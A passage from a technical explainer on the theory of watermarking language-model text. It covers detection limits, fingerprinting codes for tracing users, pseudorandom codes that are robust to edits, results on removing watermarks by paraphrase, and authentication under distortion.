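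ArcMark reaches that maximum distance in the example with pairs, because the key and the message together determine the token. Kim and colleagues measured the distance in practice by sampling the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, with a fixed key. The total variation distance from the unmarked model was 46–57% for ArcMark and 51–65% for BiMark. These figures show what an observer can learn by repeating a request under one key, so they don't contradict the capacity theorem, which assumes fresh randomness at every step.

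SimpleMark raises the probability of one target token at each step by at most a set amount. In its developers' tests, it recovered messages more often than ArcMark or BiMark with a limit of 0.15, and it remained competitive with lower limits. But its main decoder has the prompt and runs the model again to recover the next-token distributions, so it avoids one of ArcMark's two handicaps, which is decoding without those distributions.

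Closeness in total variation doesn't guarantee good text either. A limit of 0.05 would let the embedder write a completely unsuitable word one time in 20. In their tests on reasoning problems, Kim and colleagues therefore also prevented the method from multiplying a token's probability by more than 1,500. This cap took effect on about 91% of the tokens.

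## How much text is needed to detect a watermark or trace a user?

In theory, a few sentences are enough to detect a watermark or trace a user. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million needs text with about 20 bits of entropy. Identifying one user among a million, with a 0.1% risk of accusing an innocent user, takes about 30 bits. Both figures assume that the detector can rerun the model on the original prompt and that nobody has edited the text. Detectors in use can't rely on either assumption, and often need hundreds of tokens.

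### A false-positive rate for every text

The likelihood-ratio test requires the probability of a text under both hypotheses, and a watermark detector usually has neither. Human writing has no known distribution, so nobody can say how probable a particular student's essay was. The model's probability of generating the text depends on a prompt that the detector doesn't have. Tsur and colleagues remark that the classical test would be sufficient if the detector had the token distribution.

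The designer chooses how the shared randomness is generated, so the detector can use that information. Watermarking makes text depend on the random values, so detection tests whether a text is independent of them, as text written without the key is. This test is much like Maurer's version of authentication.

He et al. require the false-positive rate to be at most α for every possible source of unmarked text, including an author who always writes the same text. The limit therefore holds for each text separately, so the detector may flag any given unmarked text for at most a fraction α of the possible random values.

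Practical scores can meet this condition without any model of human writing. Under Aaronson's rule, 64 unmarked tokens receive 64 independent exponential scores, whatever the text, as long as no window of preceding tokens recurs. Repeated windows can break this independence. Suppose a person's text contains only four different windows, each occurring 16 times and always followed by the same token. The text then has only four independent scores, each counted 16 times, so its chance of reaching a total of 96 is about 15%, compared with one in 4,500 for a text without repeats. A detector can avoid this by counting each combination of window and token once.

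The guarantee also holds only on average over keys. A company that keeps one key for years will get the same result every time it tests the same essay, so a second test won't help an author whose essay happens to match the key.

### The detection limit

Let P be the distribution of the marked text, averaged over the shared randomness. He and colleagues prove that the smallest possible probability of missing a mark is

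β = min Σ (P(x) − α)₊,

where the sum is over all texts x, and (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum is over all distributions P within the permitted distance from the model's own distribution Q. For a distortion-free watermark P equals Q, so there is nothing to minimise.

No scheme can do better, because detecting a text x requires both that the embedder writes x and that the random value is one of those that lead the detector to flag x. The first event has probability P(x) and the second at most α, so both happen with probability at most min(P(x), α). Summing this bound over all texts gives the highest possible detection rate, and subtracting that rate from 1 gives the formula above.

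He and colleagues use a one-token example to show how to reach the limit. The model writes a, b or c with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙, the limit α is ¼, and the shared randomness is a number between 0 and 1.

| Shared number | 0 to ¼ | ¼ to ½ | ½ to ⅔ | ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder writes | a | b | c | a three times in four, otherwise b |
| Detector flags | a | b | c | nothing |

Each token appears as often as the model would write it without the watermark. An unmarked a or b has a ¼ chance of being falsely flagged, and an unmarked c has a ⅙ chance. The detector misses the mark when the number is above ⅔, which happens a third of the time. The formula gives the same miss rate: (½ − ¼) + (⅓ − ¼) = ⅓.

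Suppose a model chooses among M equally likely texts and α is one in a million. If M is at least a million, each text has a probability of at most α, and a perfect scheme detects every watermarked text. This requires log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits of entropy, or 20 choices between two equally likely tokens. With fewer texts, the detection rate is at most Mα. This limit is 52% at 19 bits and 26% at 18, and it halves with each bit of entropy removed.

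When texts are not equally likely, average entropy can be misleading. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with a stock refusal half the time, and otherwise with one of 2^40 equally likely replies. The entropy is 21 bits, yet any distortion-free watermark misses almost half the answers. The detector is allowed to flag the refusal for only one random value in a million, because a person could have typed the same words. It can catch every watermarked text only if each text has a probability of at most α.

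Allowing distortion can lower the miss rate. If the embedder may change the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.1, it can give the refusal 40% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the miss rate from 50% to 40%. More distortion keeps lowering the miss rate by an equal amount as long as the embedder can move probability to texts whose probabilities are below α. In the example with a, b and c, only c has a probability below α, and the embedder can lower the miss rate by at most 1/12.

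### Does better shared randomness help?

A designer can also choose the distribution of the shared random values. He et al. prove that this doesn't lower the limit, since a single continuous random number already reaches it, but it can make the detector simpler. In the table, the detector had to know the model's probabilities to place the boundaries between a, b and c. Each shared value could instead be a text, drawn with the probability that the model would write it, capped at α. Any leftover probability goes to a blank value that matches no text. When the shared value is a text, the embedder writes that text, and the detector only checks whether the text it receives matches the shared value.

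This detector doesn't need the model, but it must receive a name drawn by someone who knows the model's probabilities for that prompt. A secret key and a pseudorandom function can't supply such a name on their own. Existing schemes instead draw their random values from a fixed uniform distribution, which can be used for every prompt but makes this kind of detector almost useless for whole texts. Suppose there are 10^12 possible texts, and the model writes a million of them with equal probability. A uniformly random name almost always belongs to a text the model would never write, so the detection rate falls from 100% to one in a million.

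The optimal schemes have only been proved to exist, and they apply to whole texts. Using them would require listing every possible text, which is infeasible for anything longer than a phrase. He and colleagues say that a real language model needs a version that works token by token.

### The best coupling for one token

Tsur and colleagues solved the problem for one token and a detector without access to the token's probabilities. Their scheme randomly sorts the vocabulary into k groups, then uses the shared randomness to pick one group, each with probability 1/k. The detector flags the token if it is in the chosen group. The earlier table for "grey" and "overcast" shows the best coupling for two groups. In general, if group i has total probability pᵢ, the best coupling gives a probability of min(1/k, pᵢ) that group i is chosen and contains the token.

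Suppose a fair coin decides whether to mark the token, and the detector has to guess the result. With one shared bit, the detector can be right at most ¾ of the time. If the shared randomness takes k equally likely values, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2k), which is ⅞ for k = 4. In the example with "grey", the detector is right 60% of the time, because it flags 70% of marked tokens and 50% of unmarked ones.

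The sorting must be random, since a fixed one might always put the only two plausible tokens in the same group. Suppose the more likely of the two tokens has probability λ. Two random groups of equal size separate the tokens about half the time, so the detector is right with probability of about ¾ − λ/4. That is 62.5% when both tokens are equally likely and 55% when λ is 0.8. Tsur and colleagues prove that two-token distributions are the worst case when λ is at least ½, and that no other way of randomising the groups has a better worst case. Assigning each token to a group by coin toss is easier and works almost as well with a vocabulary of 100,000.

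They also simulated sequences of 50 tokens. When the most likely token had a probability of 0.5, their method beat the green list at every strength they tried. At 0.8, a strong green list detected more, but it changed the model's probabilities.

Working token by token in this way requires much more text than the theoretical minimum. Suppose every choice in a text is between two equally likely tokens. With two random groups, the token matches the shared bit 75% of the time if the text is marked and 50% if it isn't. A detector that counts matches needs about 180 tokens to keep false positives to one in a million and misses to 1%, nine times the theoretical minimum of 20. If the detector had access to both alternatives at every step, it could ignore the steps where both were in the same group and require a match at all the others, which would reduce the number to about 49. Most of the extra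 text is therefore needed because the detector lacks access to the other tokens the model might have chosen.

### Tracing copies when users collude

Tracing a text to the user who produced it requires a different mark for each user. Film studios and software companies faced this problem first, because they sell many copies of one work. The technique is known as fingerprinting or traitor tracing, and Moulin (2008), in *Universal Fingerprinting*, calls it essentially a multiuser version of watermarking.

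Its special difficulty is that customers can compare their copies. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, pointed out that the differences reveal where the marks are, so that the colluders can alter them. The usual model, the *marking assumption*, lets colluders change only the positions where their copies differ. Even then, a fixed code can fail. Give three users these marks:

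- User A: 0011
- User B: 0101
- User C: 0110

A pirated copy turns up with the mark 0111. A and B could have made it, because they differ in the second and third positions and can put a 1 in both. So could A and C, or B and C. Whoever the distributor accuses, the other two could have made the copy alone. Any two of three users can create the same ambiguity, whatever their binary marks, by using the majority value of the three marks in each position. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) credits Boneh and Shaw with the general result that no deterministic binary code has zero error. The distributor therefore needs secret randomness and has to accept a small risk of mistakes.

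*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) used that randomness more fully. For each position, the distributor secretly draws a probability between 0 and 1, then gives each user a 1 there with that probability. If the probability was 0.95 and the pirated copy has a 0, at least one colluder must be among the 5% of users with a 0 there. The decoder adds up such evidence into a score for each user and accuses those whose scores exceed a threshold. For n users, c colluders and an error probability ε, the length of the marks must be proportional to c² log(n/ε). This is roughly the square root of the length of Boneh and Shaw's codes, and Tardos proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor. Handling ten times as many colluders requires marks 100 times as long, but handling ten times as many users adds only a fixed amount to the length.

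Moulin found the exact capacity of fingerprinting, both under the marking assumption and under the distortion limits used for images and sound. A decoder can fail by accusing an innocent user or by missing a colluder, and Moulin argues that, for legal reasons, the rate of false accusations needs a fixed limit. The decoder must therefore have the option of accusing nobody. Because the number of colluders and the way they combined their copies are unknown, the decoder scores possible coalitions and penalises large ones. Collusion remains a concern for newer image watermarks. According to *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), averaging the marked images of K users shrinks each user's signal by a factor of √K under the paper's method.

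Chatbot users rarely receive copies of the same text, so they have less to compare, although someone could splice together answers from several accounts. Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach used the codes of Boneh, Shaw and Tardos in a 2025 language-model watermark for many users. There is now a precise answer for the simpler case in which a single user produced the whole text.

### Naming one user in a million

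In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give each of N users a separate random key. At each step, the embedder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, with lengths equal to the model's next-token probabilities. It then writes the token whose segment contains the key's next random number. For a given model and prompt, each key produces exactly one text. To trace a text, the decoder computes the model's probabilities at each step and looks for a key that would have produced every token.

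An innocent user's key produces a given text x by chance with probability p(x), the probability that the model assigns to that text. The decoder therefore names a user only if p(x) is below δ/N. The probability of naming any particular innocent user is then at most δ/N, and the probability of naming any innocent user at all is at most δ. If the model's entropy rate is h, its average entropy per token, then p(x) typically shrinks by a factor of about e^(−h) with each token. The threshold therefore requires about

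n = ln(N/δ)/h

tokens, where h is in *nats*, units of 1.44 bits.

With a million users and δ = 0.001, N/δ is a billion and its natural logarithm is 20.7. Tracing a user therefore takes about 21 tokens at 1 nat per token, or 207 tokens at 0.1 nats per token. With a hundred million users, tracing at 1 nat per token takes only five more tokens.

The formula is approximate for short texts. At 21 tokens, an average text only just passes the threshold, and a more predictable one falls short, so the decoder identifies no one. Li and colleagues prove that such failures become rare for large N if the text is longer than the formula requires by any fixed percentage. When δ is small, no other decoder for independently drawn keys can work with a substantially smaller multiple of ln N/h. In *Fundamental Trade-Offs*, He and colleagues show that a watermark with m possible messages must divide its allowed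 false-positive rate among them, which replaces α with α/m in the detection limit. With a million user numbers and a total rate of 0.001, each number is allowed a rate of one in a billion, which gives the same 30 bits.

The decoder needs less text because it refuses to answer when the text is too predictable. A simpler decoder would accept any key that fits, so it would need enough text to make chance matches rare. But most chance matches involve a few highly probable texts. Li and colleagues give the example of 2^32 users and a biased coin that lands heads one time in ten. The expected number of innocent keys that fit drops below one only after 112 tosses. The decoder with the threshold needs about 68, plus a few more to make δ small, because it names no one for the most predictable sequences.

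### Detectable but not traceable

Some texts are long enough for a detector to show that a model wrote them but too short to identify the user they were written for. In the example with 1 nat per token, a company with one key for all users could in principle detect its mark after 7 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 0.001. With a separate key for each user, identifying the user would take 21 tokens.

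For watermarks that change the model's distribution slightly, Li and colleagues prove that, within one scheme, a text can be long enough to detect the watermark but too short to trace the user. Suppose that, for each user, the marked distribution of every token has a relative entropy of at most Δ from the model's own. Then n tokens reveal at most nΔ nats about the user, and identifying one of N users requires ln N nats. With Δ = 0.05 and a million users, 100 tokens provide at most 5 of the 13.8 nats required, and every tracing method fails at least 58% of the time. Li and colleagues credit this bound to earlier work on fingerprinting, including Moulin's paper. The amount of text needed for detection is proportional to 1/Δ and does not grow with the number of users. The proof assumes that the mark remains visible after averaging over all users' keys, which is not true of a distortion-free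 watermark.

In a simulation with 4,096 users and binary tokens, detection reached 99% at 1,400 tokens, but tracing named the right user only 28% of the time at that length. Li and colleagues also tested a green-list watermark on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Detection was almost complete by about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Tracing named the right user half the time at 16 tokens with 256 users and at 61 tokens with about 270 million, an increase of 2.3 tokens for each doubling. On that trend, a million users would require about 43 tokens. With only a few hundred users, there was hardly any range of lengths at which text could be detected but not traced.

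Li and colleagues tested the entropy law itself less directly, by putting measured entropy rates into the formulas. The rates for GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B ranged from 3.80 down to 2.34 nats per token. At those rates, the formula gives 6 to 9 tokens to trace one of a million users with δ = 0.001. The simpler decoder would need about 1.6 times as much text on all three models, which suggests that this ratio depends little on the model. The detection and tracing runs used GPT-2 alone, and all three models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

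### Why practical schemes need far more text

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection limit is under 7 bits of entropy. OpenAI's detector, set to that rate, still missed about a fifth of 200-token psychology passages. Three differences from the ideal explain much of a gap like this.

A public detector usually has no prompt, so it can't exclude the forced tokens, which add noise but no evidence. Some watermarks also deliberately leave part of the model's entropy unused, as in the "warm" or "cold" example.

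The third difference is editing. Li and colleagues' decoder requires every token to match, so changing a single word defeats it. A decoder that allows mismatches also makes wrong keys more likely to fit by chance. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely words, and an editor swaps one in ten for its alternative. A decoder that tolerates this many mismatches gets only 0.531 bits of evidence from each token, the capacity of the noisy line in the first section. The 30 bits needed for a million users then take about 56 tokens instead of 30, even if the decoder knows both words at every step. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they shift the text out of alignment with the key.

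Li and colleagues leave open how much text tracing requires when the decoder has to tolerate edits. The required length may still follow the entropy rate, or it may be as long as the simpler decoder needs. Their decoder also checks every key one by one, which is practical for a million users but not for a 64-bit message, where it would have to search 18 billion billion keys.

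## What changes when an attacker can rewrite the text?

The attackers in the classical theorems change symbols in place, within a distortion limit. Someone editing text can also delete words, insert new ones, move sentences and rephrase whole paragraphs. Coding theorists use the term *edit channel* for an attack that inserts, deletes and substitutes symbols.

Since 2024, cryptographers have designed watermarks that provably survive edits to a fixed fraction of a text. So far, these guarantees hold only for text that is much longer or less predictable than a typical chatbot answer. No watermark can survive an attacker who can turn an answer into any other answer of the same quality.

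### One deleted word

Suppose the key supplies one random value for each word, in order, of the sentence "The old lighthouse keeper walked slowly down to the harbour". If an editor deletes "old", the eight words after it all move up one place. The detector now compares "lighthouse" with the value meant for "old", "keeper" with the value meant for "lighthouse", and so on. Of the nine words left, only "The" is still compared with the right value.

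Now suppose that each word's value is instead a hash, a random-looking number computed from the key and the two words before it. Deleting "old" changes those two words only for "lighthouse" and "keeper", so seven of the nine words keep their values.

If a watermark scores each token using the w tokens before it, one deletion can spoil up to w scores and one substitution up to w + 1. Scattered edits therefore do much more harm than the same number of edits in one block. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability e, a token's score stays intact with probability (1 − e)^(w+1). For a window of four tokens, that is 59% when e is 10% and 3% when e is 50%. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) estimates that such schemes tolerate an error rate of only about 1/w.

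Position-based values can also work if the detector searches for the alignment that fits best. Christ and Gunn call a scheme of this kind highly robust. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rejects position-based values as vulnerable to deletions, but this is true only of a detector that compares position by position. The weakness of such a scheme is that every answer favours the same tokens in the same places. If many sequences are stored and varied between answers, as Mistral does with its keyrings, the detector must search them all.

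### Codewords that look random

Christ and Gunn wanted fresh randomness for every answer and a detector that needs no window. They introduced the *pseudorandom code*, an error-correcting code whose codewords can't be distinguished from coin tosses by any feasible computation without the key. Someone with the key can still recognise a codeword after many of its bits have changed. These two properties are hard to combine because error correction relies on structure, which random strings lack.

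The watermarking software writes tokens as strings of bits and chooses them using a fresh codeword instead of the usual coin tosses. The coupling is the same as in the earlier table for "grey" and "overcast", where the token disagreed with its bit 30% of the time. The text is therefore a damaged copy of the codeword even before anyone edits it, and the detector tries to decode the text. If an editor then flips a random 10% of the bits, the disagreement rate rises from 30% to 34%.

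The key to Christ and Gunn's code is a long list of small sets of positions. If {2, 3, 7} is one of the sets, then bits 2, 3 and 7 of a codeword contain an even number of ones, as they do in 10110010. Coding theorists call such a rule a *parity check*, and the checks are *sparse* if each involves few positions. The code works as follows:

1. The embedder picks a random string that satisfies every check.
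2. It flips a fixed fraction of the bits at random, and adds a fixed random string modulo 2. Without that string, a text of all zeros would pass every check.
3. The detector subtracts the fixed string from the text's bits and counts how many checks hold.

Unmarked text satisfies about half the checks. If each bit of a marked text is wrong with probability p, a check on t positions holds with probability

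½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.

Suppose the detector uses 10,000 checks on three positions each, and errors from all sources leave 30% of the bits wrong. Marked text then satisfies about 5,320 checks. Unmarked text satisfies about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the detector can easily tell them apart. If each check involved 13 positions, the marked text's average lead would be a small fraction of one check. Checks that large would work only with less noise. With 10% of the bits wrong, for example, the lead would be 275 checks.

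But small checks are easier to find. There are about 170 billion ways to choose three positions out of 10,000, few enough for a computer to try them all, while the roughly 10^42 ways to choose 13 are too many to try. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of positions in each check, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the block length, because larger checks could not withstand a constant error rate and checks of a fixed size would be too easy to find.

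The proof that codewords look random relies on an assumption called *learning parity with noise*. Suppose you are given many sums, modulo 2, of known selections from a list of secret bits. Gaussian elimination quickly recovers the bits if every sum is correct, but fails if a fixed fraction are wrong, because each step combines several sums and accumulates their errors. The assumption is that no feasible computation can even distinguish the noisy sums from coin tosses.

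The hidden checks must also be hard to detect in the code. Christ and Gunn ensure this either by also assuming that a planted sparse relation is hard to detect, or by using a stronger version of the first assumption and a smaller code. Either way, for any p below one half, there is a code that survives changes to a fraction p of its bits, whichever bits the attacker picks.

That result applies to long blocks. Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, cite an earlier study of the parity-check code. It found that blocks would have to be far longer than the output of current language models for an attack to require 2^128 operations, a common standard in cryptography.

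### Edits that move the text

Sparse parity checks tolerate changed bits but not missing ones. If an editor deletes the first bit, the set {2, 3, 7} picks out what used to be bits 3, 4 and 8, which need not contain an even number of ones. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit can therefore corrupt a check even when it falls outside the check's positions.

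Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by encoding each codeword bit as the majority value in a long block of otherwise random text bits. Suppose there are 100 blocks of 10,001 bits and half of all the bits are deleted at random. The decoder cuts the remaining bits into 100 equal blocks of about 5,000. The block boundaries are off by a few hundred bits at most, because random deletions are spread almost evenly. Ignoring the model's own noise, the majority in each block still matches the codeword bit a little under three times in four, and the parity-check code can correct the rest.

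An editor who deletes only the first tenth of the bits damages this code more, because the decoder then reads the eleventh block as the first. The example also requires a million bits, or roughly 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

Golowich and Moitra, in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, removed the restriction to random deletions by making order irrelevant. They treat each symbol of the text as a number that points to a position in a binary codeword. The codeword has a 1 at every position that the text mentions and a 0 everywhere else. For the codeword 0110100101, which has ones in positions 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10, the text could be

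8, 3, 10, 3, 5, 2, 8.

If an editor deletes the 10, the decoder reads 0110100100, which has one wrong bit and no shifted bits. An insertion also changes at most one bit, a substitution changes at most two, and reordering the symbols changes none. The text is about 0.69 times as long as the codeword because a random list of that length includes about half the positions, which matches the share of ones in a random codeword.

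The language model causes more errors than the editor, since it often gives the required symbol little or no probability. Golowich and Moitra therefore assign many different symbols to each position and keep the assignment secret. With enough symbols per position, the code can survive edits to nearly all of its symbols, enough to tolerate both the model's errors and the editor's.

The resulting watermark survives insertions, deletions and substitutions that affect up to a constant fraction of the text. But this requires a large vocabulary and high-entropy text. In Golowich and Moitra's theorem, a parameter α sets the tolerated fraction of edits at α²/48, and the text must have more than 6α times the highest entropy its vocabulary allows. For α = 0.1, the text needs over 60% of the maximum entropy, and the guarantee covers one edit in 4,800 tokens. If the code uses 1,000 symbols, the theorem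 also requires a vocabulary of about 10^98 tokens. Better proofs could improve these constants, but Golowich and Moitra acknowledge that the vocabularies of typical language models are probably too small. They suggest treating groups of consecutive tokens as single symbols.

### Stronger codes and their limits

Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. The maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 16.6 bits per token. They built the first pseudorandom code that uses a binary alphabet and survives a constant fraction of edits, wherever the editor makes them. It survives these edits even if the editor knows the detection key and has unlimited computing power.

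Christ and colleagues start from a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial at many points. The key shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols separately at each one, and every codeword also gets fresh random errors. They conjecture that the result looks random, and show that dropping any of these three steps would make the method insecure in general. Earlier codes hid small patterns that an attacker could search for, but this decoder uses the whole codeword, so there is no known small pattern to find.

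The watermark works at any constant entropy per token, but the fraction of edits it is guaranteed to tolerate scales roughly as the seventh power of that entropy, so halving the entropy divides this fraction by about 128.

Liu and Sakzad calculated how secure this kind of code is at realistic lengths. For 300-word answers from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, between 2^29 and 2^58 answers marked with one key would be enough to reveal the mark statistically. Even the lower figure, about 540 million, is too many for an ordinary user to collect, but it is far below the standard of 2^128. Answers would need 1,000–1,600 words from GPT-2 or 3,500–4,400 from Llama-2-7B to meet that standard against their test. This result doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the number of answers required grows faster than any polynomial in the block length.

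Their measurements also show that about 65% of the binary choices in Llama-2-7B's text were so predictable that they carried almost no trace of the codeword. The embedder can skip these choices, but each token then carries fewer code bits. In Liu and Sakzad's simplified model, the standard decoder fails if more than 29% of the remaining bits are wrong on average. A text made up of choices like the one between "grey" and "overcast" would have 30% of its bits wrong, so the decoder would fail even before anyone edited the text.

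Christ and colleagues' code requires a secret key for embedding, but Huang and colleagues built binary codes whose encoding key can be public. These codes carry almost one message bit for every two code bits. They use a random mapping that turns k edits into a number of in-place changes proportional to k², which a parity-check code can then correct. Because of the square, the fraction of edits they tolerate shrinks as blocks grow. They might allow on the order of 100 edits in a block of 10,000 bits, but only 1,000 in a block of a million.

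Any such public code that carries a message can withstand only a limited fraction of deletions. Two long random strings of bits typically have a common subsequence at least 79.3% as long as either string. An attacker who deletes a little over 20.7% of the bits can therefore reduce codewords for two different messages to the same string, and no decoder can then recover both messages. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes* (Dehmel and Li, 2026) proves this limit for attackers who can use the public encoder. The limit does not apply to edits chosen independently of the key and the codeword, or to zero-bit codes with a secret key.

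A code can tolerate in-place changes to at most half of its bits. Replacing every bit with a fresh coin toss changes about half of them and leaves a random string, which a detector with a low false-positive rate has to reject. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no code can exceed this limit and that simple codes can come arbitrarily close to it. With q possible symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q. The limit applies to the code's symbols, and a routine image operation may be enough to reach it. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images marked with a pseudorandom code, about half of the hidden bits flipped and the mark disappeared, although the pictures looked intact.

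### What tests on edited text show

*ArcMark* tested its watermark, which carries a message but isn't built on a pseudorandom code, with back-translation, translating randomly chosen sentences into French and back into English. The table shows the percentage of Llama3-8B texts from which the decoder recovered the complete two-byte message. The percentages in the headings are the probability that a given sentence was translated.

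| Tokens | ArcMark, no edits | ArcMark, 10% | ArcMark, 20% | ArcMark, 30% | BiMark, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.3 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 97.0 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| 300 | 97.6 | 95.5 | 93.3 | 90.4 | 77.1 |

With 30% of the sentences translated, ArcMark needs about 300 tokens to match its accuracy on 100 tokens of unedited text. On Qwen3-8B, this translation lowers its accuracy at 300 tokens from 93.7% to 83.4%. *ArcMark* reports that, for three-byte messages on all three models tested, the method did better with 30% of sentences translated than BiMark did on unedited text.

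This is a fairly gentle test, because on average at least 70% of the sentences are left untranslated. ArcMark's random values depend on the previous three tokens, so an untranslated sentence keeps all its values except perhaps those of its first three tokens. The results therefore show that the code can tolerate losing part of the text, but they are little evidence of how it performs when every sentence has changed.

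Chao and colleagues combine a window of preceding tokens with an ordinary error-correcting code. The window, masked with a secret string, supplies a short message, which the code expands into a longer codeword that guides the choice of the next few tokens. The detector decodes those tokens and counts how many of the resulting bits match the message. Changing one token in the window corrupts only that token's bits of the message, whereas it would completely change a hash of the window. In tests on Llama-3-8B, they found that the method withstood random insertions and deletions, translation and paraphrasing better than several alternatives did.

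Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's textGrain dropped to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. Detection should fall steeply for any method that relies on a window. With a window of four tokens, random replacements at that rate would leave 24% of the scores intact.

### Can any watermark survive a complete rewrite?

The guarantees above all limit how much the attacker may change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, instead limit the damage to quality. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse, and they prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

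- The attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small changes that preserve quality, and these changes are varied enough to lead from any response to an essentially random one of the same quality.

This conclusion follows from the need to avoid false positives. If a detector may flag only 1% of texts written without the key, it can flag a random good response only about 1% of the time. An attacker who can produce such a response will therefore almost always evade detection, whatever the watermark. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three watermarks for language models, including the green list, and removed all of them with minor loss of quality.

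The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a limited number of edits, so it is compatible with all the codes described above. Francati and colleagues observe that the theorem also doesn't specify when the mark disappears.

In Moulin and O'Sullivan's Gaussian game, the capacity falls to zero once the attacker is allowed enough distortion to replace the whole signal with zeros, but doing so also erases everything worth copying. A picture's watermark is protected because moving the picture far enough from the original to remove the watermark also makes the picture less valuable. This is often not true of text. A rewritten essay may share hardly a sentence with the original and still be just as useful to a student who wants to hand it in.

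The more acceptable wordings a text has, the more room there is for a watermark, but the more ways an attacker can rewrite it. If only one wording is acceptable, the attacker has no other wording to switch to, but the embedder can't hide a watermark either.

The usual reply is that rewriting takes effort or lowers the text's quality. Francati and colleagues say that removing a watermark typically takes extensive edits that alter the content, and that paraphrasing often succeeds only partly and makes the text worse. Golowich and Moitra add that an attacker with enough resources could train an unmarked model anyway, so a watermark should be judged by how well it resists people with limited resources.

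This reply is convincing for people who paste in an answer and correct a few words. It is weaker for anyone who can have a good unmarked model do the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Better paraphrasing would reduce the effort and loss of quality that the reply depends on.

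## Can a text watermark prove who wrote a text?

An ordinary text watermark cannot prove who wrote a text. At most, it shows that one company's model chose many of the words. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude picks every word, and that nothing in the mark identifies the user. The ideas in a translation may be entirely someone else's.

A watermark also doesn't show that the model's wording is unchanged. An authentication code rejects a message if a single symbol has changed, whereas a robust watermark has to remain detectable after such changes. Readers who want to know what an author wrote need a check between these two, which would accept a corrected typo but reject a reversed conclusion.

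### Recovering what the author released

*Authentication with Distortion Criteria* (Martinian, Wornell and Chen, 2005) resolves this conflict by changing what the decoder outputs. In its model, an author alters an original slightly and releases the result. An editor changes the released version, honestly or not, and publishes it. The reader, who shares a secret key with the author, runs a decoder that uses the edited version only as evidence of what the author released. The decoder outputs either a reconstruction of the original or a warning that no trustworthy reconstruction is possible.

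A reconstruction is *authentic* if, given the original and the released version, it does not depend on anything the editor did. Legitimate editing is whatever fits a *reference channel*, such as flipping a fraction p of the bits at random. The reference channel is a published rule for how much editors may change, not a prediction of how they will behave. If they follow it, the decoder must almost always produce a reconstruction within a permitted error. The probability that it produces an inauthentic reconstruction must tend to zero as the block length grows, whatever the editors do.

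Suppose a pixel has brightness 101 and legitimate editing changes it by at most 4. The codewords are public and are the multiples of 10, but a secret key marks only half of them as admissible. If 100 is not admissible but 110 is, the author releases 110, the nearest admissible codeword. An editor then brightens the pixel to 113. The reader rounds this to 110, which is admissible, and outputs 110, removing the edit. If a forger changes the pixel to 140, the reader rejects it unless 140 is admissible, which is true half the time.

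In a long signal, each codeword covers the whole block, so the admissible share can be far smaller. With 10,000 symbols, the author can make one codeword in 2^100 admissible. This reduces the choice of codewords by 0.01 bits per symbol, so the nearest admissible codeword is almost as close to the original as the nearest codeword overall.

The general theorem uses Gel'fand and Pinsker's difference again. A pair of distortions, one for the author's changes and one for the error in the reconstruction, is achievable if and only if some U meets both limits and satisfies

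I(U;Y) − I(U;S) ≥ 0.

Here S is the original, Y is the edited version, and the reader computes the reconstruction from U. In watermarking, this difference is the rate of the hidden message. Here it only has to be non-negative, because the author sends no separate message and the reader just has to recover the codeword that describes the original.

The next table shows the theorem's results for an original made of fair coin tosses and a reference channel that flips 20% of the bits. It also shows the results for a common alternative, in which the author compresses the original, signs the compressed version, and embeds the signed version as a robust watermark.

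| Bits the author may change | Error in the best reconstruction | Error with an embedded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 29% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

If the author changes nothing, the reader can trust nothing and has to guess. Changing 20% of the bits lets the reader recover the released version exactly, so the only remaining error is the 20% that the author changed. Without the security requirement, the author could leave the original alone and the reader could accept the edited copy, which would also be 20% wrong. Security therefore requires giving the editor an altered copy to work from.

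Embedding a copy is inefficient because it encodes the description of the original as if it were an unrelated message. To reduce the error to 20%, the author would have to change half the bits, which means discarding the original. The gap between the embedded copy and the best reconstruction is much wider for a strong Gaussian signal. If the original has variance 1,000 and the author's changes and the editing noise each have variance 1, the best reconstruction has a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 500 for the embedded copy.

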